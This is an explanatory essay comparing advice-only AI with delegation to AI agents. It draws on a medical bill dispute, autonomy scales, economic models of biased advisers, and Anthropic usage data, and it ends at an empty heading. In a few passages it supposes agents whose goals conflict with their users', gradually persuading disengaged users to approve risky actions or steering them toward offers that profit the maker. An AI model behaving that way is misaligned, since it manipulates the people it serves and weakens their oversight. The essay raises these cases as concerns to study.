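# Unequal kinds of AI delegation and who keeps meaningful control

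## Asking AI for advice, handing it the task, and keeping control

People use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own affairs in two main ways. Advised users have an advice-only tool, an AI system that informs or recommends while they decide and act. Delegating users set the goal and perhaps check the result, while the AI chooses the steps and carries them out. This arrangement is called delegation, or full automation, and the software that does the work is an AI agent, which plans and takes actions through other software on someone's behalf. Many people are also managed persons, who live with AI they never asked for because an employer, an insurer or a platform runs it.

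The positions may differ in how much control they give people over their own affairs and in how they leave people open to influence. Many studies look at one position, but few compare advice with delegation on the same task.

### One medical bill, three positions

Sally, an American in her forties, called ahead about a breast ultrasound and learned that her insurance would cover it, but her insurer refused to pay after the procedure. When she appealed, staff passed her back and forth and took days to return her voicemails. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* includes her story and draws on focus groups and a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover doctor-recommended care for them or a family member. Only about half of those people appealed. The others often thought an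 appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal, or didn't know whom to contact. Among people who contested a refusal to pay for care they had already received, a third got the bill reduced or cancelled.

If Sally had used an advice-only tool, such as a chatbot, she could have pasted in the refusal and asked what it meant and how to answer it. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, offers a similar service for free. Its software analyses the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. Patients also use AI to look for errors in hospital bills, though experts warn in IBTimes UK's *AI Could Uncover Hidden Medical Bill Discounts for Patients* (2026) that the technology may misclassify charges and expose private data. Counterforce's Shah told the local news outlet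 CityView that "the letter isn't where the game ends." Sally would still have had to judge the draft, send it and wait on the phone.

Users who delegate a task can have the AI make the phone calls too. Counterforce has been testing a voice agent, Maxwell, that calls insurers to follow up on appeals. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's xAI, already calls businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Sheer Health gives advice for free, using both AI and staff to answer billing questions, but charges patients who want the company to fight a denial for them.

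The insurer also uses automation. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large health insurers in 16 US states, 84% used AI for some operational purpose and 44% used it to adjudicate claims. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used it. The predictive models provide little explanation for recommending approval or denial, so patients have trouble contesting the reasoning. One person can hold more than one position at the same time. Whichever kind of help Sally chose, she would also be a managed person here, because the insurer picks the system that handles her claim.

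### The steps between advice and delegation

Engineers graded automation long before chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its short history with Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. A single scale doesn't show which part of the job the machine does, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000): gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

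For the ultrasound bill, gathering means collecting the invoice, the policy and the refusal. Analysis means comparing the charge with the policy's terms. The choice is whether to pay, negotiate or appeal, and the action is the letter, the call or the payment. An advice-only tool covers the first two stages and, when it recommends an option, part of the third. An agent can cover all four.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A user who asks a chatbot for advice and lets it gather and analyze the information still makes the choice, but from a summary and options she did not put together. If the chatbot missed a clause in the policy, she is unlikely to think of appealing on that ground.

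A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels based on the user's role. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Direct the whole workflow |
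| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for preferences and expertise | Pause it and request changes, often without being able to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve or reject, supply passwords, set in advance what needs approval |
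| 5. Observer | Does everything | Read the activity log, press an emergency off-switch |

The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse because the agent stops to ask the user something at both. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a research report. At the third level, it may ask what the user wants from the report. At the fourth, it has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it. With Sally's bill, a third-level agent would ask what settlement she would accept, while a fourth-level agent would present a settlement for her approval.

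Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and can do so separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a crude one that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. If they are right, users go from operators to observers because companies decide that their products should consult them less often, not simply because models improve.

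Labels in scales like this one can mean different things to different authors. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one with a level called "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a human calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human whom the agent asks. More importantly here, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so the insurer is the user of its claims system and could be at any of the five levels, but the scale doesn't assign the patient a level.

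### What meaningful control consists of

Meaningful control over an AI system means being able to set its goal, see what it does, change or stop it, and leave without losing too much. People often have only some of these abilities. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a passenger in a driverless taxi, who sets the goal by naming the destination but leaves every turn and split-second manoeuvre to the car. Feng and colleagues' observer can read a full log and shut the agent down but cannot change its course. A person managed by an AI system may get a notice explaining a decision but have no say in what the system is for.

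The fourth part, leaving, depends on what a person has already handed over. Stephan Bisaha reports in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) that agents work better the more personal data people give them, from emails to bank accounts. A user who switched to a rival after a year of sharing that data with one agent would have to start again. Managed persons often need someone else to give them a way out, and lawmakers have begun to require one. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

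Control over the AI also differs from control over one's affairs. A user who asks a chatbot for advice has nearly complete control over it, since she can ignore it or close the window, but that gives her no power over the insurer. A user who delegates the task may understand little of what her agent did on the phone and still get the bill cancelled, as she wanted. Much of the disagreement about whether delegation empowers people comes from measuring one kind of control and drawing conclusions about the other.

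Formal control is the right to decide, and real control is determining what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made this distinction for authority inside organisations in 1997. In insurance review, for example, the law requires many US plans to have a medical professional review every denial, so a human holds formal control. But Mello and colleagues worry that when AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer opens the file with a "right" answer already in mind, and that insurers press reviewers to follow the recommendation. They call this a "toothless human-in-the-loop". Nobody knows how often it happens, and they concede that concrete evidence on how insurers use these tools remains scarce. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary. Of the four stages, this would remove AI from gathering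 and analysis so that the human choice at the third stage is meaningful.

Patients can be in the reviewer's position. Oscar, a man in his thirties in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, could have contested a refusal to cover his lab tests, but he was busy and worried about his credit, so he paid. An advised user who follows every recommendation without checking has little more than formal control. The same is true of an approver who clicks yes to everything, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. Grok Bot's subscribers, by contrast, are legally responsible for phone calls whose wording they did not choose.

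### Influence through beliefs and through choices

An AI, or whoever shapes it, influences a person by changing what they believe, what they want or what is done on their behalf. Advice can influence a person only through their own thinking. If a chatbot tells Sally that the charge is correct, she can still ask a friend or call a patients' helpline before she believes it and pays. When she delegates the task, an agent can change the outcome without persuading her of anything. If it accepts a 20% discount when the insurer would have paid in full, it changes her bank balance, and she may never learn that she could have got more.

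The second kind of influence is often welcome. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, asked Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to clear out his old emails. Muse came back with a way to save $50, which he had not asked for, NPR reports. Lindsey was delighted. But Muse had chosen what to look for and what to show him, and a company could use the same opportunity to promote an offer that earns it money. Nothing in Lindsey's case suggests that Meta did this, but such an offer would have looked the same to him.

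In practice, advice and delegation overlap. A person approving an agent's actions relies on what the agent shows them, so the agent can get its way by shaping what they believe. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They pose this as an open question for designers and give no example of it happening.

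### From the digital divide to agentic inequality

Research on unequal use of technology centers on the digital divide. Early researchers counted who had a computer and an internet connection, which is the first level of the divide. Jan van Dijk argued that motivation, skills and patterns of use still divided people who had physical access. Eszter Hargittai watched people look for information on the web, found large differences in how well they managed, and in 2002 named this the second-level divide. In 2015, Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper added a third level, the unequal benefits that people with similar access and skill can draw from being online. AI agents complicate the second level because a user who delegates an appeal needs less skill to write it but more skill to notice when the agent has written it badly.

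Sharp, Bilgin, Gabriel and Hammond, in a framework they revised in August 2026, argue that agents also create a new kind of divide. They define agentic inequality as disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in what those agents can do. Its three dimensions are availability (whether a person can use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents a person or organisation can run at once). All three matter in the bill dispute. Grok Bot works for paying subscribers, and a weaker agent may misread the charges. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has adopted about 1,000 AI tools, while the patient may have only one.

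Sharp and his co-authors argue that having better AI agents differs from owning a better computer because agents act as delegates. A tool amplifies its user's effort, so what it can achieve is limited by the user's hours. Someone with enough agents can pursue many goals at once with little extra effort. Delegates also deal with each other. When a patient's agent bargains with an insurer's agent, the difference in their quality may directly affect how much money each side gets, whereas two people with unequal word processors still do the arguing themselves.

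They treat dependence as something that magnifies the other three differences, rather than as a separate dimension. For example, a patient who contests one bill through an agent loses little if the agent's company then raises its price, but a patient who has used it for every bill for five years, and no longer knows how an appeal works, is badly exposed to the same price rise, a worse model or a cap on use.

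One objection, which the paper itself raises, is that societies already accept that some people can afford excellent lawyers and others cannot. The paper leaves open whether unequal agents deserve the same tolerance or whether their scale and autonomy call for a stricter standard. It also suggests that agents could narrow existing divides under the right conditions, and it discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be of real use. The framework still lacks data. The paper calls for figures on who deploys agents at each income level and on how far free agents trail paid ones, and it describes automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as largely unmeasured.

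### Two opposite hypotheses

A simple and plausible hypothesis is that people gain power when they delegate tasks to AI and fall behind when they only get advice. If half of the people whom insurers refuse never appeal, and those who do spend weeks chasing answers, then good advice can clear up the confusion, but people still have to do the chasing themselves. An agent could handle both. As organisations automate their own side, a person who must still do everything by hand falls further behind.

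The opposite hypothesis is that people give up control when they hand AI a task but not when they ask it for advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as they cede more control. They rank systems on a scale by who controls what. At the bottom, a model processes text and the human controls everything; in the middle, the human decides which functions exist while the system decides which to run, when and how; at the top, the system writes and runs its own code. Early errors then compound through later steps, and an outsider who hijacks the agent can reach any private data it holds. Some researchers worry that humanity as a whole could lose control, which they call gradual disempowerment. Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of products and earlier research, and did not measure what happened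 to users. They acknowledge that agents become more helpful as autonomy rises, but favour agents that leave people some control.

Neither hypothesis clearly covers the managed person, such as a courier under algorithmic management, where software assigns and rates the work. To test the hypotheses directly for the other two positions, researchers could give similar patients the same disputed bill, some with a chatbot to advise them and others with an agent to act for them. They would then record what each patient paid, whether the patient could explain what had been done in their name, and whether they could still have undone it.

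## An economic model of advice and delegation

Economists compared advice with delegation on a single task long before today's AI chatbots. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Wouter Dessein (2002) examined when she should let the expert decide instead of asking for advice. Neither paper concerns AI, but an AI system can fill the expert's role if the company behind it has interests that differ from the user's.

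*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies the standard example to personal savings. An investor chooses what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, x, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only her adviser knows it. Her loss is the square of the gap between the share she invests and x, so a miss of 0.2 causes four times the loss of a miss of 0.1. The adviser earns a commission and would like her to invest x + b, where b is the adviser's bias. She knows how large b is.

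### Why advice loses information

With no advice, her best guess is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she delegates, the adviser invests x + b every time, so she loses b², which is 0.010 when the bias is 0.1.

Advice is harder to work out because she can't take it at face value. Suppose the adviser reported x truthfully and she believed it. When x was 0.3, the adviser could say 0.4 instead and get exactly what it wanted. Knowing this, she would mark the number down, the adviser would exaggerate more to compensate, and precise numbers would stop meaning anything. Crawford and Sobel showed that only coarse messages survive this. The adviser can credibly tell her which of several ranges x falls in, and nothing finer. (The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, put right. The theorem stands.)

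At a bias of 0.1 there are two ranges. The adviser says "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She invests the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When x is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either investment, so it is indifferent between the two words. It prefers "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when x is above, so it reports the range truthfully.

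For any bias, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. N ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Taking the largest N that fits, her average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. At a bias of 0.1, the terms are 0.021 and 0.010, so she loses 0.031 in total, the smallest loss possible with advice. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes (Wolitzky, 2024), points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the listener ignores it, although economists usually assume that the two sides settle on the most informative one.

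| Bias b | Ranges N | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation | Loss deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Delegation is better than advice whenever the advice conveys any information. When the bias is 0.25 or more, advice conveys nothing, but delegation is still better than guessing until the bias reaches about 0.29. Ottaviani attributes this result to commitment. An investor who keeps the right to decide can't promise not to correct for the bias, so the adviser holds information back. If she delegates, the adviser uses everything it knows, and she loses only a fixed amount from its bias.

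By her own measure, the delegating investor loses less than the sceptical listener, but her adviser influences her more. She invests 0.1 too much every time, which favours the adviser. The sceptical listener's errors in the two directions cancel out, so her investments are right on average and her adviser has not moved them in its favour.

Dessein extended the comparison to other distributions and loss functions and found that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, if the investor already knew x to within a band 0.2 wide, her average loss from guessing the middle would be only 0.003, and delegating to an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would triple it.

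### Limits and vetoes

Instead of delegating everything or nothing, an investor can set limits. Ottaviani uses Bengt Holmström's result that her best policy is to let the adviser choose any share up to 1 − b. The cap binds only when x is high, where it stops the adviser from choosing the largest shares. Her loss falls to b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.1 the reduction is small (from 0.010 to 0.0087), but at 0.3 the loss falls from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the loss from deciding alone. A spending limit on an AI agent works the same way, though the user has to know how biased the agent is to set the ideal limit.

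Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who expects a refusal proposes whatever will pass, so the proposal reflects less of what the expert knows. On the five-level scale of agent autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed, the approver's main remaining power is to approve or reject. Dessein's result concerns an expert's motives rather than its mistakes, and users have another reason to want a veto because agents make mistakes.

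### A listener who believes what she hears

Crawford and Sobel's listener knows the adviser's bias and accounts for it when interpreting each message. Suppose instead that she believes whatever she is told, and that the adviser can name any number, even one above 1 (which would mean borrowing to invest). The adviser says x + b, she invests x + b, and she loses b². She would lose the same amount by delegating, so keeping the right to decide doesn't help her. For a user like this, a chatbot and an agent with the same bias lead to the same investment, and the only difference is who places the order. A later section covers experiments on deference to AI advice, which bear on how closely real people resemble this listener.

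A credulous investor does worse when the adviser can't tell her from a sceptic. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an adviser that addresses a crowd of both. If a share q of the crowd is credulous, an adviser with bias b says x + b/q. With a bias of 0.1 and half the crowd credulous, it says x + 0.2. The sceptics subtract 0.2, invest x and lose nothing. The credulous invest x + 0.2 and lose 0.04, four times what they would lose by delegating, so they would do better to give up the right to decide. The average investment is x + 0.1, which is what the adviser wanted.

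The result depends on the adviser always being able to exaggerate further. Kartik and colleagues assume that the right answer has no upper limit, as with a share price. If there is a limit, the adviser's messages reveal the truth only up to some threshold below it. In Ottaviani's version, teaching some investors to be sceptical raises the average loss, because the adviser exaggerates more to compensate and the investors who still believe the advice lose more. This is a gloomy implication for consumer education, but the same caution applies, as he suspects it would not hold if investments had to stay between 0 and 1.

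Whether bias is profitable also depends on the mix of sceptical and credulous listeners. If everyone is sceptical, a commission only destroys information and a firm would gain by dropping it, but credulous customers make commissions worth paying. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible case for forcing banks to separate research from sales. A company that sells an AI adviser to the general public is in much the same position as the bank.

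### What a weaker agent costs

The adviser has been perfectly competent so far. Suppose instead that an agent aims at x + b and misses by a random error with mean zero and variance s². The user's loss from delegating is then b² + s². With a bias of 0.1 and a typical error (s) of 0.1, she loses 0.020, still less than the 0.031 she would lose with advice from a perfectly informed adviser. If the typical error is 0.15, her loss from delegating is 0.033 and advice is slightly better. If it is 0.3, her loss is 0.10 and she would do better to ignore the agent and guess.

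An agent that misreads a form or clicks on the wrong fund harms only a user who delegates, because an advised user fills in the form herself. The agent's ignorance, however, harms both kinds of user. In Ottaviani's version, the adviser knows x with probability t and otherwise has a random number that it can't distinguish from the truth. The expected loss from delegation is then b² + (1 − t²)/12, which is still lower than the loss from advice whenever advice is informative.

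Under this formula, a biased agent can serve its user better than an unbiased but less accurate one. An unbiased agent with a typical error of 0.2 gives its user a loss of 0.040, while an agent with a bias of 0.1 and a typical error of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.0125. A user who can afford only the less accurate agent therefore loses about three times as much as one whose agent favours its maker. The bargaining experiments described later measure differences between real agents.

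### Who has the information, and who bothers to get it

In Crawford and Sobel's model, only the expert is ever informed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let both sides choose how much effort to put into becoming informed. A principal and an agent each study a set of possible projects. If the principal learns which is best for her, she picks it. If she learns nothing and the agent proposes a project, she approves it, since she might do worse by choosing blindly. She holds formal authority in both cases, but in the second the agent has real authority. A principal with too many decisions to investigate approves many projects she would have rejected had she looked into them.

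If she delegates formally, she also has less reason to study the projects herself. Suppose the agent finds its favourite project nine times out of ten, and that this project is worth on average 80% as much to her as her own favourite. While she can overrule the agent, she can expect 72% of her best outcome without doing any work, so being informed is worth the other 28%. Once the agent has the final say, being informed is worth only 10%, because her knowledge matters only in the one case in ten when the agent has found nothing. She therefore studies the projects less, while the agent studies them more because it can no longer be overruled.

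In Aghion and Tirole's account, the main benefit of delegation is the subordinate's extra effort, which may not carry over to software. An employee whose boss keeps overruling her may stop trying, but an AI agent's effort depends largely on how its developer trained it and how much computing power it gets. Delegating to an AI still weakens the user's incentive to stay informed. If the extra effort doesn't carry over, people who delegate to AI face the drawback that Aghion and Tirole describe without much of the gain, although they do save time.

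What they call contingent delegation lies between the extremes. The agent acts without permission, and the principal can reverse the decision at some loss to herself. She does so only when she finds that the damage exceeds that loss. An emergency off-switch gives a user this kind of control, and minor damage will go uncorrected.

In one model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed side gets its way whoever formally decides, but in their later model (2017), the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who makes the decision learns what serves its own interests, while one who only advises knows that the listener will discount self-serving advice. In some settings, the adviser therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them. Advice then works better than delegation, the reverse of the result in the table.

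### Applying the model to AI

A few recent works apply these ideas directly to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI that supports managers' decisions. When the system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, it can gain real authority even though a manager signs off.

Bias is the hardest part of the model to apply to AI delegation, because the investor knows b and an AI user usually doesn't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) keeps the squared loss but lets users misjudge how far the AI's choices depart from their own wishes. Users can delegate without effort or devote attention to studying the problem themselves. On the scale used here, a user who believes the bias is 0.1 when it is 0.3 delegates expecting to lose 0.010 but loses 0.090, more than if she had guessed. The AI in that model also acts the same way for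 every user, so it serves people with typical preferences well and others badly.

Advice can even work better than delegation when the listener doesn't know the direction of the adviser's bias. Ottaviani takes an adviser who is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. The listener has no reason to adjust the advice in either direction, so she follows it except near the ends of the scale. Her loss is 0.0087, slightly less than the 0.010 under unrestricted delegation.

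*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models a user who is uncertain about an AI's values, accuracy and reach (what it is able to do). To be willing to delegate every possible decision, the user needs the AI's values to match their own almost perfectly. But a misaligned AI can still be worth delegating to if it can do much more than a perfectly aligned one could.

The model leaves out several things that matter for control. Crawford and Sobel's adviser chooses what to say after learning x, whereas a company settles much of a chatbot's behaviour before any user types a question. Wolitzky notes that a sender who can commit to a policy in advance can achieve more than one who can't, and such a policy might be honest or skilfully slanted. People may also mind handing over a decision for reasons other than the result. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reviews earlier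 research that found people especially reluctant to delegate moral choices.

The investor also decides only once, so the model leaves out any loss of skill. Suppose that she at first knew x to within a band 0.2 wide, then delegated for five years and forgot what she knew. Her expected loss from deciding alone would rise from 0.003 to 0.083. Delegating, with an expected loss of 0.010, was worse than deciding alone at the start but is now her best option. She would do better delegating than guessing at any bias up to 0.29, so the agent's maker could raise its bias a long way before she had reason to stop.

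The model also leaves out the interests of anyone other than the principal and the expert. When an insurer hands claims to an AI system, the insurer is the principal and the system is the expert. Neither side's payoff includes the patient's loss, so an arrangement may suit the insurer perfectly because it refuses her claim.

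## Which countries and customers hand over whole tasks

The investor in the economic model can delegate whenever it suits her, but real users need an agent, the money to pay for it and some idea of how to use it. Data from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, show that in countries that use Claude little, most of them poorer, people hand over a larger share of their tasks than in countries that use it heavily. This partly contradicts the expectation that people in rich countries would hand over whole tasks while people in poor countries ask for advice. But people in the heavy-use countries turn to Claude so much more often that they probably still hand over many more tasks per head.

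### How Anthropic counts delegation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations from one week in August 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude, not human researchers, read the conversations. It matched them to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the work each occupation involves, and sorted the conversations into five modes. Sally's disputed ultrasound bill could lead to a conversation in any of the five.

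| Mode | Group | What Sally might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A finished appeal letter |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A corrected letter, after the insurer rejects the first one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Help working through the letter paragraph by paragraph |
| Learning | Augmentation | An explanation of the refusal |
| Validation | Augmentation | Comments on a letter she wrote herself |

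Automation here means less than delegation to an agent. When Claude writes a letter for Sally, she still decides whether to send it. The category also includes trivial jobs, such as translating a paragraph into French, an example from Anthropic's January 2026 report, *Economic Primitives*. That task is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic now also rates autonomy, the degree to which users leave decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5.

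Appel and colleagues compare countries by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scores 4.6 and India 0.27, so use per working-age person is about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Across countries, a 1% higher GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more use per person.

### Low-use countries delegate a larger share

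Countries also use Claude for different work. Coding makes up over half of its use in India but only about a third worldwide, and some tasks suit automation better than others. To allow for this, Appel and colleagues calculated how much automation to expect from each country's mix of tasks. Suppose a country's conversations are 60% coding and 40% writing, and users worldwide automate 55% of coding and 40% of writing. The expected automation rate is then 49%. If the country's actual rate is 55%, its users delegate six percentage points more than their mix of tasks explains.

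After this adjustment, each additional point on the usage index was associated with about three percentage points less automation. (In a web summary, Anthropic describes the result as 3% less automation for every 1% more use, which is far steeper than the relationship in the full report.) At the full report's rate, Indians would automate about 13 percentage points more of their conversations than Singaporeans doing the same work.

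This difference is in the share of conversations that are automated, and it reverses for the number of tasks handed over per person. If Indians automated 58% of their conversations and Singaporeans 45%, the average working-age Singaporean would still hand Claude about 13 times as many tasks as the average working-age Indian.

The result also doesn't show that poorer people delegate more. Appel and colleagues compared whole countries, not users with different incomes, and Claude's users in India may be mostly well-paid software developers. In Anthropic's November 2025 data, the relationship between use and automation was not statistically significant across US states. The adjustment for tasks is also rough because, as Anthropic notes, a single O*NET category such as debugging can cover both fixing a small error and overhauling a codebase.

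### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Over eight months, the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39%, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time, though only temporarily.

| Data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

Anthropic concluded that the August figures had overstated the growth of automation, and suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had since encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. Some of the change may also come from how the conversations were classified. When Appel and colleagues had an older version of Claude classify the August conversations, it put automation at 45% instead of 49%.

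Despite the reversal, people in high-use countries still automated less in November, and they also gave Claude less autonomy. Use remained very uneven across countries. In its March report, *Learning Curves*, Anthropic (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use had risen from 45% to 48% between November and February. Use across US states was converging, though more slowly than Anthropic had first estimated.

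Business customers automate more than consumers. In August 2025, 77% of the traffic through Anthropic's API, which companies and developers use to build Claude into their own software, showed automation, against about half of consumer conversations. But a program typically sends a request and accepts the reply, and Anthropic sees each exchange separately, so it can miss corrections that a customer makes over several requests. API customers also gave Claude less autonomy than consumers did in the November data. A company that has Claude sort thousands of emails into fixed categories, for example, automates a lot of work but leaves Claude few decisions.

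In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) found that larger and more valuable US public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Adoption alone doesn't show whether their employees use it for advice or for whole tasks.

By June 2026, many people were using Claude through products designed for longer tasks. Anthropic (2026) compared one of these, the coding agent Claude Code, with chat and Cowork, its agent for general work. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Across all conversations, Claude Code users gave the AI 0.37 points more autonomy on the five-point scale, and the gap was 0.26 points when both groups used the same class of model.

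This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. People may also pick Claude Code because they want to delegate, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the product's design.

### Possible reasons for the country pattern

Appel and colleagues suggested that early adopters might be more willing to automate, which would matter most in countries where few people use Claude. The March report complicates this suggestion, because Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier made far fewer directive requests than newer users and worked through tasks with Claude more often.

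People who had used Claude for longer also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points. The gap was three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four when it also controlled for country, model and type of use. Practice may have taught them to work with Claude, but people who found it useless had probably stopped using it. Claude itself also judged which conversations succeeded.

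If new users delegate more, low-use countries could show more automation because more of their users are new. To check this, researchers would need to compare equally experienced users in different countries.

Skill could have a similar effect. Someone who can spot a weak argument in an appeal letter has a reason to ask for another draft, while someone who can't may accept the first one. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage in spring 2026, people in high-income countries said AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work on its own. People with at least 15 years of work experience also gave figures about ten points lower than beginners did. They may keep more of the work because they can add more to it.

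In the survey, the people who automated the most work were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, and they reported learning from AI as often as everyone else. But these are people's own assessments, and AI enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect better results. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills could erode even while they feel they are learning.

Lack of time could push people towards delegation too. The January report suggests that users in richer countries may have more free time and steadier internet access, though it offers this to explain their personal use of Claude. Someone with a poor connection or few messages left has good reason to ask for a whole letter at once, and so does someone writing in a second language who may find it hard to discuss the tone of each paragraph. Either request would count as directive, even if the person would have preferred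 to work through the letter with Claude. Anthropic has not tested whether these factors explain the country pattern.

All of this evidence comes from one company's customers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity all link higher national income to more use, but that there is little comparable evidence from Chinese platforms. In countries where most people use another chatbot, the few who choose Claude may be unusual. Surveys can't yet fill the gap. One by the research group Epoch AI included only 201 Claude users, so its estimates of their incomes are imprecise. Suspicious accounts can also distort the figures. Appel and colleagues found signs of coordinated abuse and an unusually high directive score in Utah, although their checks suggested that this was not driving the results.

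### Who takes up an agent

Perplexity's data support the original assumption better. The company's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can send emails, book flights and buy things. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025. Adoption and use were both higher in countries with higher GDP per person and more years of schooling, though income here is again a country average. People in digital technology made up 28% of adopters, and those in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship brought the total to more than 70%.

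Yang and colleagues measured who uses an agent that acts on websites and how heavily, while Anthropic's country comparison measures the share of Claude conversations in which the user hands over a task. A shopkeeper in Lagos who has Claude write all her letters to suppliers, but has no agent that could send them, would add to Nigeria's share in Anthropic's data without counting as an agent user.

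Wealth and education only partly explain how widely people use AI. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews between April and July 2025. Many kept using AI after serious errors because they felt it made them more capable. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. Ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, and she had to make the slides herself, but she kept using it.

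People whose lives were less stable, for example because they lacked money or support, tended to use AI for more things and to report larger gains. Angela, who juggled several jobs and had recently lost a parent, treated a chatbot as trainer, nutritionist and "big sister". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a strong circle of friends, used AI mainly for work. People who felt more capable rarely felt they had more power over employers, government or technology, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains people felt may be illusory. The sample is small and consists of enthusiastic users, most of whom had chatbots rather than agents, so it helps explain who relies on AI for advice but is weak evidence about who delegates tasks to it.

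Agents can also be hard to use. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. Participants were generally impressed but ran into serious problems, partly because the agents' abilities did not match participants' expectations. People with access to an agent may go back to asking for advice because delegating goes badly.

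### Subscriptions and usage limits

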